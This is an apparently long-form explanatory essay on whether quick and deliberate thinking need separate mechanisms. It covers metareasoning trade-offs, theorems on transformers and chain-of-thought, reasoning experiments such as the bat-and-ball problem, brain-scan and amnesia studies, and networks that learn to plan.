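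The ideal amount of thought can be small. Lieder and Griffiths describe a result by Vul and colleagues about an agent that chooses an action by simulating possible outcomes. If carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it, the agent does best to run a single simulation and act on the result. More simulations become worthwhile as the stakes rise.

### When two systems are better than one

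An agent could avoid metareasoning by having a separate rule of thumb for every situation, but it would then have an enormous number of rules to choose from. It could also treat every problem the same way, which wastes effort on easy problems or gives too little to hard ones. *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) studies a compromise in which the agent chooses from a small set of systems that perform different amounts of computation.

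In outline, the quantity to maximise is

*value of a menu = average over problems of (utility of the result − cost of thinking) − cost of choosing from the menu*

where the agent uses the best system on the menu for each problem. A longer menu can only increase the first term, because it offers a closer match to each problem. It also makes the choice more costly. Milli and colleagues worked out the best menu for a single decision between two alternatives, and for planning in a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which actions have uncertain results and affect what the agent faces next. The best number of systems depended on how much the problems varied and on how costly metareasoning was. When two was the best number, one system was fast and made many errors, and the other was slow and accurate.

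A follow-up by the same group, *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), asks why the mind would have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". Its answer is a trade-off between the flexibility of having several systems and the time and effort of choosing between them.

This is a good argument for having a few standard levels of effort, but not for separate machinery, because a "system" in these models is characterised by how much computation it performs. A single mechanism that can stop after ten steps or continue for a thousand already provides two such systems to choose between.

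### An example of allocation

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works and what happens when a machine chooses the wrong process. Suppose that 80% of the problems it receives are easy and 20% are hard. Its fast process uses 1 unit of resources per problem and its slow process uses 20. Both get 98% of the easy problems right. On hard problems, the fast process gets 30% right and the slow one 90%. A right answer is worth 100 of the same units and a wrong one is worth nothing.

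| Policy | Net value per easy problem | Net value per hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 98 − 1 = 97 | 30 − 1 = 29 | 83.4 |
| Always slow | 98 − 20 = 78 | 90 − 20 = 70 | 76.4 |
| Perfect allocation | 97 (fast) | 70 (slow) | 91.6 |

A machine with only one process should have the fast one, even though that process fails on most hard problems. Adding the slow process raises the average by 8.2 if the machine always chooses the right process, so it is worth adding only if choosing lowers the average by less than 8.2.

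The mix of problems matters as much as the loss from choosing between processes. If a share *h* of the problems are hard, perfect allocation gains 41*h* over always using the fast process and 19(1 − *h*) over always using the slow one. When nearly all the problems are of one kind, one of these gains is close to zero and the machine should use a single process. Having both processes gains at most about 13 over the better single process, when about 32% of the problems are hard. If choosing loses more than that, one process is best whatever the mix.

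A third process usually adds less than the second. Suppose half of the hard problems are only moderately hard, and a medium process costing 6 gets 90% of those right. It nets 84 on each, compared with 70 for the slow process, but these are a tenth of all problems, so the average rises by only 1.4. The machine should have three processes if each one after the first adds 1 to the cost of choosing, two if each adds 2, and one if each adds 10.

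So far the machine has always chosen correctly. Now suppose it sends a fraction *e* of the easy problems to the slow process and the same fraction of the hard ones to the fast process. Each misallocated easy problem wastes 19. Each misallocated hard problem loses 60 in accuracy and saves 19 in cost, a net loss of 41. The average value is then

*91.6 − (0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 41)e = 91.6 − 23.4e*

which falls below the value of always using the fast process when *e* exceeds about 0.35. A machine that tossed a coin would average 79.9, so it would do better without its slow process, however good that process is.

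The two error rates need not be equal. Neglecting one hard problem causes more than twice the loss of overthinking one easy problem. But easy problems are four times as common here, so overthinking 10% of them adds 1.5 to the average loss, while neglecting 10% of the hard ones adds 0.8. A designer who looked only at the worst individual failures would probably make this machine deliberate too much.

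These calculations don't depend on the number of networks. They are the same for a router as for a single model that decides whether to write a chain of thought. The two can differ in the information available for the decision and in the time and compute it takes.

A router that uses only the question can be small and need little compute, but some questions look easy and turn out to be hard. A model that has started on a problem may detect that its attempt is going badly. Suppose the model makes a fast attempt at every problem before deciding whether to deliberate. This lowers its score by 1 on each problem that it then works through slowly, so its best possible average is 91.4 instead of 91.6. If the attempt reduces misallocations from 15% to 5%, the model averages 90.2, compared with 88.1 for a router that uses only the question and has nothing deducted for reading it.

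A separate design can do the same thing if its router waits for the fast component's answer before deciding. But it may lack access to signs of uncertainty inside the fast network unless engineers pass them on.

In both designs, the decision can be learned. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will perform, then choose the one that best balances performance against time and effort. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to a single language model. The training procedure scores and filters the model's chains of reasoning using the value of computation, then trains the model on those that remain. Theory does not determine how small *e* can become in practice, which depends on how well real routers and models judge difficulty.

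### What a network can do in one pass

The example assumed that one network could supply both processes. There are theorems about this for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer updates a set of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to update at once but does not add layers, so a transformer with 40 layers can carry out at most 40 rounds of updating in sequence in a single pass.

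For some problems, many units working in parallel can substitute well for a sequence of steps. A person might check whether a long list of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones by going through it item by item, but the order of the items doesn't matter, so a network can count all the ones at the same time.

Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Suppose there are five different cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the row, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. Mathematicians call this the word problem of the group S5. The obvious method is to follow the cups through the instructions one at a time. A team could be faster by merging the instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. They would need only ten rounds for 1,024 instructions and twenty for a million, but the number of rounds keeps growing with the list,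 while a network's number of layers stays the same.

Researchers make the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, and can take any number of inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier proved that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reviews related results that express such limits in logic instead of circuits.

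The cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. Complexity theorists widely conjectured that the two classes are different, but the theorems about transformers had to assume this.

### How writing and rereading lifts the limit

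A transformer can get past the limit by writing down where the cups are after each instruction. Each pass reads the latest arrangement and the next instruction, then writes the new arrangement. A pass therefore applies only one instruction, and it can use all the model's layers to do so. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

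In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared transformers with standard models of computation and showed that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how many it is allowed to write.

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems that need memory in proportion to log *n* |
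| In proportion to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than *n* |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little. If standard conjectures hold, it is too few to determine whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. The method that Merrill and Sabharwal describe does this in at most about *n*² steps. Li and colleagues explain why short chains are weak. There are only 1,024 possible chains of ten binary tokens, so a wide circuit can try them all at once and use the consistent one. This stops being feasible once the chain grows much faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

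The proofs for longer chains are constructions, so they show how one network could deliberate. To simulate a machine with a fixed number of states, the transformer writes the machine's current state as a token. On the next pass, it reads that state and the next input symbol, then finds the new state using a table in its parameters.

To imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the transformer also needs a record of what is on the machine's tape. The chain lists every change to the tape, and the transformer finds the current symbol at any position by looking for the latest change there. Finding exactly the right entry is hard. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by representing each position as a direction in space, so that two entries match perfectly only if their positions are equal. The chain then serves as a full working memory, since newer entries supersede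 older ones.

These constructions need stronger assumptions than the limits do. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Their version gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. They also slightly generalise the usual step that rescales numbers between layers, and the Turing machine proof requires that a token not attend to itself. Commercial transformers do not meet these conditions exactly.

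Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a model that is more realistic in one respect. Every number has a fixed number of digits, and the network rounds after each operation, as real hardware does. Without a chain, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0 because its circuits have no MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, however, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. To prove this, Li and colleagues have the transformer compute one gate per step, reading the values of the gate's two inputs from the chain or the question and writing the output. The advantage of writing steps in this setting therefore does not depend on any conjecture.

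The limitation is that the result is non-uniform, meaning it allows a different network for each input length. The numbers that encode each token's position in the transformer also store the circuit's plan, so a longer problem may need a new plan.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem and three other tasks. Without a chain, accuracy on the cup problem was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. With a chain, even shallow networks did well. Because a chain also gives the network more to learn from, they added a condition in which the network was trained to predict the intermediate results but could not output them and use them as input for later steps. On the three tasks thought to need serial work, including the cup problem, these networks still did worse than those with a chain, which supports the depth explanation. But the researchers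 designed the chains themselves, and tested whether the network could predict each step when given the correct earlier steps.

### What a trained network loses without its chain

The theorems so far concern the best network that could exist. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends them to any trained transformer. It defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that fixed-depth circuits can reach on it. Averages matter because a problem can be outside TC0 even if some fixed-depth circuit solves all but a tiny share of its cases, and a user might never notice the exceptions.

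He and colleagues prove that if someone replaces a transformer's chain with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it is trained. They also prove that a fixed-depth computation must be able to recover the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the transformer itself produces the answer in one more pass. All the long serial work therefore happens while the transformer writes the chain.

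For a version of the cup problem that uses only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements, He and colleagues put the limit on accuracy without a chain at chance, citing a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. This limit holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ. Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. Those trained with a chain solved the problem at every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Those trained without a chain did well on short lists of instructions and got worse as the lists grew, though deeper networks stayed accurate on longer lists.

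They then tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. He and colleagues say their theorems predict exactly this. It is weaker evidence than their results on the cups, because nobody knows the ceiling for these benchmarks. A model that has learned to answer after a long chain may also do badly without one for reasons unrelated to depth. The experiment shows that these models rely on their chains, but a different fixed-depth network might solve many of the same problems without one.

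*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes the assumptions by covering the kind of attention that real models use, at low precision. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares writing text with reasoning that stays inside the network, which is another way to repeat a computation.

### A loop and a memory, but no second network

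According to the theorems, a network solving a problem that needs more serial steps than it has layers must have a loop, so that the computation can continue as long as necessary, and a memory that carries results from one round to the next. A single transformer that takes its own output as input has both.

A second network is not required, and adding one does not by itself remove the limit of fixed depth. He and colleagues prove that any procedure with a fixed number of stages, each of fixed depth, is itself a fixed-depth computation. Two transformers run one after the other, once each, are in effect one deeper transformer. It can follow the cups through a somewhat longer list, but the limit remains. A separate slow component gets past the limit only if it has a loop and a memory of its own, as a search program does.

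The mathematics therefore shows that quick and deliberate answers can share their parts, but it is less informative about composition. The cup problem passes the strict test for composition because the network could immediately answer the question "where are the cups after this one instruction?" In the general construction by Li and colleagues, however, each step computes one gate of a circuit, which doesn't answer any question a user would ask. Also, only the slow process uses a plan to determine which gate comes next. This plan plays the same role as the control rules in the Common Model's multiplication of 17 × 24.

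Some problems that people need System 2 to solve don't inherently require serial steps. Multiplication is in TC0 for numbers of any length, and so is adding up a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues prove that transformers with sufficiently wide layers can solve every problem in TC0 in one pass, given precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. So a transformer could in principle work out 17 × 24 or total a twenty-item shopping bill without intermediate steps. People need steps for such problems because their quick processes are limited, and the same may be true of a particular trained network. Problems like the cups are the only ones for which the theorems guarantee that steps are necessary, and only once the list is long enough.

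The theorems also don't show that a single network is the most efficient way to deliberate. Every written step requires another pass through the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. An ordinary program on a cheap computer can follow a million cup rearrangements in a fraction of a second, while a large transformer would need a million passes. An engineer can therefore still have good reasons to add a separate component, such as cost, reliability or ease of testing, but doesn't need one to get past the depth limit.

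The largest gap between these theorems and AI design is that the theorems don't cover training. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their parameters by hand, and they warn that their constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Training might produce a shortcut that works for short lists of instructions but fails for longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested studying whether reinforcement learning, among other methods, would help transformers use intermediate steps better. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses learning, including whether it carries over to longer problems.

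## Experiments on people and their brains

The theorems show that a single network could give both quick and deliberate answers, but they don't show that the brain works this way. Psychologists study this by limiting people's chance to deliberate and recording which answers they can still give. Neuroscientists scan healthy people while they make choices, and study what patients can still do after damage to part of the brain.

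### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people answer 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

The psychologist Shane Frederick published the problem in 2005, in a three-question test of whether people reflect on their first answer. It became the standard illustration of the default-interventionist account, which holds that System 1 produces the answer 10 cents and that people who answer 5 cents deliberated and overrode it.

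Response times seem to support this. *Slower is not always better* (2017) found that correct answers to the problem took longer than the answer of 10 cents. But as Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?*, this doesn't show what people thought of first. Someone who starts calculating immediately, without ever considering 10 cents, will also be slow.

Some groups find bat-and-ball problems much easier than others. In *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* (2024), students averaged 68% accuracy on them online and 87% with pen and paper, though time pressure made the tempting mistake more common.

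### Asking for two answers

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a two-response design, in which participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a second answer. Thompson's participants rarely changed their answers, which suggested that most people who ended up right had been right from the start. But the participants could have deliberated before giving their first answer.

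Bago and De Neys tried to prevent this in four experiments with 419 people in total. In the first, 101 people were only told to answer at once. In the second, 104 people had three seconds for the first answer, about as long as a separate group had needed to read the problem and click. In the third, 99 people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, which occupies working memory. The fourth, with 115 people, combined the deadline and the dots.

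These experiments used base-rate and logic problems instead of the bat and ball. A base-rate problem might describe a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers, mention that one member is strong, and ask which that person is more likely to be. The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but the much larger number of engineers favors the other answer. A logic problem asks whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, "roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

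The table gives the results for problems in which the tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Second answer | Base-rate problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Most often, people answered wrong at first and deliberation failed to correct them, as the standard account predicts. Surprisingly, when the second answer was right, the first had already been right in 74.8% of the base-rate cases and 87.6% of the logic cases. Neither the deadline nor the dots made people less likely to be right both times.

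Each problem had only two options, so some of these first answers must have been lucky guesses. The experiments also included easy versions, in which the tempting answer was right, and these allow a rough estimate of how many. If people only guessed or gave in to temptation, they would be wrong on the easy versions as often as they were right on the hard ones. First answers were wrong on about 8% of the easy base-rate problems and right on 33% of the hard ones. For the logic problems, the figures were about 23% and 46%. If people guessed equally often on both versions, guessing could explain about half of the correct first answers to the hard logic problems but only a quarter of those to the hard base-rate problems.

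A base-rate problem requires little reasoning. A participant only has to pick the larger group, whose size appears on the screen last, with the question. Quick correct answers show that people can use the numbers without deliberating, but they don't show that System 1 can do a multi-step calculation.

The bat-and-ball problem is a harder test because solving it takes some algebra or a shortcut. Bago and De Neys (2019) report seven studies of it in *The Smart System 1* and again question whether right answers depend on correcting a wrong intuition. But few people get this problem right at first, and Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested whether brief training could change that in *From bias to sound intuiting*.

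In a preliminary study, 21% of 104 people solved the original bat-and-ball problem. They then read a few sentences explaining why the answer is 5 cents and not 10, and 68% solved a similar problem about a banana and an apple. After a second explanation, they saw a problem about an office with 150 pens and pencils and 100 more pens than pencils. They had six and a half seconds to read the question, solve it and choose from four options. Of those who answered in time, 54% were right.

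Boissin and colleagues then ran their two main experiments, with 99 people each, in which participants gave their first answer under time pressure and memory load. After training, most participants gave a correct first answer. A follow-up found that the effect lasted at least two months.

In the Common Model, practice also turns a worked-out answer into a quick one, but here a couple of short explanations were enough. Participants may have noticed that they could find the number of pencils by subtracting 100 from 150 and then halving the result. Six and a half seconds is long enough for both calculations, so some people in the preliminary study may have deliberated quickly. This is less likely in the main experiments because of the memory load, but nobody knows how much load or time pressure rules deliberation out.

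People also differ in how accurate their first answers are. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with being right at first and only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. This weakens the argument that individual differences are evidence of a separate system for deliberation, because people who score well on intelligence tests may reason well partly by having better intuitions.

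In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) fitted six models to data from two-response studies to test whether the first and second answers require different mechanisms. In each model, support for the right answer and for the tempting wrong one builds up over time, and the first to reach a threshold becomes the response. Some versions allowed the rate of build-up or the strength of inhibition to change between the first answer and the second, as a dual-system theory would suggest. The simplest version, which kept the same settings throughout, gave the best fit for about 70% of participants.

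These results are preliminary, but they show how a difference between quick and slow answers could come from one mechanism running for longer. They are less informative about what deliberation consists of, because the models contain no intermediate steps. The models would describe a person who solved an equation in the same terms as a person who waited until one answer felt right.

### Whether quick logic is logic

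People who answer wrongly also seem to notice that something is wrong. They tend to take longer and feel less confident when the tempting answer is wrong than when it is right, even when a deadline or a memory load limits deliberation. Bago, Frey and colleagues, in *Fast and slow thinking*, recorded the brain's electrical activity during base-rate problems and found early signs of conflict between the tempting answer and the correct one. In earlier work by Simon Handley and colleagues, people asked to judge only whether a conclusion was believable were slower and made more mistakes when its logical validity conflicted with its believability. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) also varied what people had to judge, and concluded that Type 1 processing can detect a problem's logical structure.

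Critics suspect that people are responding to something simpler than logic. Valid and invalid arguments may also differ in their wording. If, for example, a valid argument's conclusion resembles its premises more closely, someone who prefers conclusions that match the premises will appear sensitive to logic. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) examines this possibility using training in deduction, and *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) states its conclusion in its subtitle, "All heuristics, no logic". If an invalid argument that looks valid can also slow people down, the conflict they detect may be between two rules of thumb. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects more broadly that measuring how one process interferes with another reveals little about how the second process works on its own.

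Meyer and Frederick (2023) are among the critics of the evidence that people solve the bat-and-ball problem intuitively, which they reassess in an appendix to *The formation and revision of intuitions*. They also found that many people stick to the wrong answer, 10 cents, even after seeing simple arithmetic that contradicts it, so deliberation does not guarantee a correction.

It matters a great deal to a theory of intuition whether quick answers depend on logic or on matching, but it matters less to the choice between one system and two. In both cases, a quick process produces an answer that psychologists had attributed to deliberation, perhaps without taking the same steps. The finding that quick and deliberate thinking can reach the same answer is therefore not evidence that they share a mechanism.

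### How uncertainty could start deliberation

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) uses these experiments to argue against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that System 1 cannot produce some answers. In one of the largest studies he reviews, time pressure and similar constraints reduced accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%. Two-response studies found the same pattern when people judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five, or decided how much money to share. He admits that such evidence can never completely refute exclusivity, because a critic can always say that the constraints were too weak.

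His other argument is about what makes System 2 start. If it starts only when its answer differs from System 1's, it must already have been running to produce that answer. A third system that compared the two answers would also have to wait for System 2 to finish. Running both systems all the time would avoid the problem but waste the effort that quick thinking is supposed to save.

De Neys therefore gives the decision to System 1. In his model, a problem can prompt several intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. With two intuitions, *I₁* and *I₂*, uncertainty is

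*U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|*

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. It can then strengthen or weaken the intuitions or produce a new one, and it stops when *U* falls below the threshold again.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.7. One reader of the bat-and-ball problem has an intuition of 10 cents with strength 0.9 and one of 5 cents with strength 0.3. Uncertainty is 0.4, so this reader answers 10 cents at once. For another reader, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7. Uncertainty is 0.9, so this reader deliberates. The reader checks the sum for 10 cents and gets $1.20, which lowers the strength of that intuition to 0.2. Uncertainty is now 0.5, so deliberation stops and the reader answers 5 cents.

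This resembles a router that waits for the fast component's attempt before deciding whether to call the slow one. Both can miss confident errors. A reader with a single strong intuition of 10 cents has little uncertainty and will never check it.

De Neys argues that such a switch forces theorists to give up exclusivity, because a conflict between intuitions can signal a mistake only if one of them is the right answer. But his own formula may let them keep it, since a single weak intuition also produces high uncertainty. A reader could start deliberating because 10 cents feels doubtful, without any intuition that the answer is 5 cents. People can also learn that a puzzle with an obvious answer is probably a trick. Such signals are less reliable than a direct conflict with the right answer, but this is consistent with people often failing to notice their mistakes.

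In another commentary, Dewey separates producing an answer from selecting it. System 1 might produce both 5 cents and 10 cents, while only System 2 could select 5 cents over the tempting 10 cents. Dewey considers this kind of exclusivity coherent. The two-response studies are evidence against a strict version of it, because many participants selected the right answer under pressure.

Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, argue that research on how people work out what others believe provides abundant evidence for exclusivity. In a 2013 experiment by Jason Low and Joseph Watts, people's eye movements anticipated the actions of someone who was wrong about where an object was, but not those of someone who was wrong about what the object was, although adults could correctly say what that person would do. Low and colleagues accept that practice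 might make any slow conclusion quick. But this shows only that some fast process could reach it, and people's existing fast processes may be unable to.

This reply is the strongest, and it limits De Neys's conclusion to problems whose principles people have already learned. Most of the problems in his evidence are of that kind, since educated adults have studied fractions, probabilities and simple algebra at school. He agrees that people must deliberate when no intuition comes to mind, as most people must to work out 17 × 24. He also says his argument applies equally to theories with one type of processing and theories with two, so even if he is entirely right, it doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are.

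### Whether the features form two groups

Some critics doubt that quick and deliberate thinking are two distinct kinds of thinking. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that theories of two systems were too vague to test properly, and that researchers had not shown that the features assigned to each system occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the second argument in 2018 about four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. A skilled typist, for example, intends to write a word and can stop at will, but finds each key with little effort and no conscious search.

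*How Many Minds Do We Need?* (Mugg, 2015) argues from similar cases that people have one reasoning system with many modes, like a mixing board with a separate switch or slider for each pair of features. Mugg argues that experiments can test this proposal because it rules out a person holding two contradictory beliefs produced by simultaneous reasoning processes. Sloman thought the Linda problem revealed such beliefs, but Mugg replies that being drawn to an answer is not the same as believing it.

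In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson jointly replied to Melnikoff and Bargh by distinguishing defining features from correlates. Evans and Stanovich had already complained that critics such as Keren and Schul attack a whole class of theories rather than any particular one.

The reply deals with the typist counterexample, but Mugg points out that a theory with only one or two defining features explains much less, because it no longer predicts that deliberate thinking will be slow, conscious or controlled. If its defenders restore those predictions, the counterexamples apply again. But Samuels's distinction between clusters and mechanisms implies that people could still have two mechanisms even if the features don't cluster.

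### Repeating what paid off and planning ahead

Brain scans can show whether signals from two kinds of process stay separate. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues scanned 17 people as they played a game called the two-step task. On each turn, the player picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y otherwise, and B does the reverse. There, the player makes another choice and may win money. The chance of winning with each option changes slowly, so players have to keep learning.

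Suppose a player picks A, happens to land on Y, and wins. Under what researchers call a model-free strategy, the player repeats the winning choice and picks A again. A model-based player uses a map of the game and switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to Y.

The players' choices showed a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Daw and colleagues also looked at the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that responds when a reward is better or worse than expected. Its signals reflected both model-free and model-based expectations, although the prevailing theory had linked them to model-free learning. They reflected model-based expectations more strongly in players whose choices were more model-based.

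This counts against the idea of two systems that work separately until they compete over the final choice. It doesn't rule out separate mechanisms whose results are combined in or before the striatum, because a scan of one area can show that two kinds of information come together there, but not whether one mechanism or two produced them.

The mixture in people's choices is even weaker evidence for two systems. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that players with better instructions made mostly model-based choices. They also showed that the usual analysis can find a mixture when a player is planning with a mistaken model of the game. Training neural networks on the task is another way to test whether this behaviour requires two mechanisms.

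The two strategies also match System 1 and System 2 only loosely. Ross Otto and colleagues found in 2013 that a memory load made people's choices more model-free, so planning in this game seems to use working memory. But looking one move ahead takes very little deliberation, and a practised player might learn to switch to B after a rare win without planning.

### What amnesia separates

In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards, Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days, though each day he did not remember having done it before.

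Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire found stronger evidence of separate memory systems in 1996. Participants learned to predict rain or sunshine from cards that gave only unreliable clues. People with amnesia at first learned as well as healthy people but remembered little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, remembered the session well but had trouble learning the predictions. Each group did poorly at something the other did well, which is hard to explain as damage weakening a single memory system.

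These two kinds of memory correspond well to declarative and procedural memory in the Common Model, but neither is a reasoning system. After his operation, Molaison could repeat a short string of digits and scored above average on an intelligence test, so he could evidently still deliberate about problems small enough to hold in working memory.

Damage to memory can look like damage to deliberation. Oliver Vikbladh and colleagues reported in 2019 that patients who had lost part of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue, planned less in the two-step task than healthy people did. Planning in this task depends on knowing which symbol usually leads to which screen. A patient who had trouble storing or using that knowledge would plan badly even if planning did not need a separate system.

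Evidence on whether deliberation is made up of intuitive steps would have to come from people who have lost quick answers and kept deliberate ones, or the reverse. In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who, after a brain haemorrhage, could no longer reliably recall sums as simple as 5 + 7. He still understood arithmetic and could often reach the answer by counting. He could therefore still deliberate after losing many quick answers, but each step of his counting, adding one, was a quick operation that he had kept.

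If deliberation consists of quick operations, an injury that destroys all the quick operations used in a piece of reasoning must also disrupt that reasoning. A clear case of a patient who lost those operations but kept the reasoning would refute composition. A patient who still gives quick answers but can no longer deliberate would settle much less, because the injury might have either destroyed a separate system or damaged the working memory that carries results between quick steps.

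### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model as a whole in 2021. They matched its five components to brain regions and used scans of 200 people doing seven tasks to estimate how activity in each region influenced the others. They then compared the connections the model predicts with six rival arrangements. In three, the regions formed a hierarchy, and in the other three, one region served as a hub for the rest. The Common Model fitted best in every task.

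The result is some evidence that the same components, connected in the same way, contribute to very different kinds of thinking. But none of the six rival models had a separate component for deliberation, so the study didn't test Conway-Smith and West's conclusion against its main alternative. It also compared whole tasks, each of which may involve both quick and deliberate thinking. A more direct test would estimate the connections in the same people while they recall 7 × 4 and while they work out 17 × 24.

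## Training experiments: does deliberation arise without being built in?

In the two-step task, researchers count it as a sign of planning when a player picks A, wins on the unlikely screen Y and then switches to B. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a network could learn to make that switch without a built-in planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a first version of the experiment, and a 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex describes a fuller one.

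### Small networks that behave as if they plan

Their network was recurrent, meaning that its activity on one turn fed into the next, which gave it a memory. On each turn it received its previous action and the reward that followed. The training method was model-free and simply made actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected.

After training, the researchers froze the network's parameters. The network still adapted its choices during each new game, because it now learned through changes in its activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes this as a slow learning process that gives rise to a fast one. The network's choices looked model-based when Wang and colleagues applied the standard analysis. So one network, trained only by reward, reproduced behaviour that many researchers had taken as evidence of a separate planning system.

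There is a simpler explanation than planning. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) presents evidence that the activity of such networks works as a running estimate of the current task. In the two-step task, the estimate might be that screen Y is currently giving good rewards. A network could learn to pick B whenever it has that estimate, and so make the same choices as if it were planning, without working out on each turn where A and B lead.

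*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) used Sokoban, a game in which such shortcuts are harder to find. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The team trained a network with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.01 for each move. The network had three layers, each with its own memory for every part of the grid, and ran through all three layers three times before each move. It had no component for simulating moves or searching through them.

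After a billion steps of play, Guez and colleagues' network, which had a memory laid out like the game's grid, solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%. When the researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, their network's success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-like memory did not improve with the extra steps.

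A designed search procedure still solved more of the hardest levels than the network did. A nine-layer version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of testing. A tree search program guided by a small network solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### Reading a network's plans and changing them

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of network on an 8 × 8 grid and looked for plans in its memory. They reasoned that, for each square, a network that plans might store the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never" if no such push will happen. It might also store the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.

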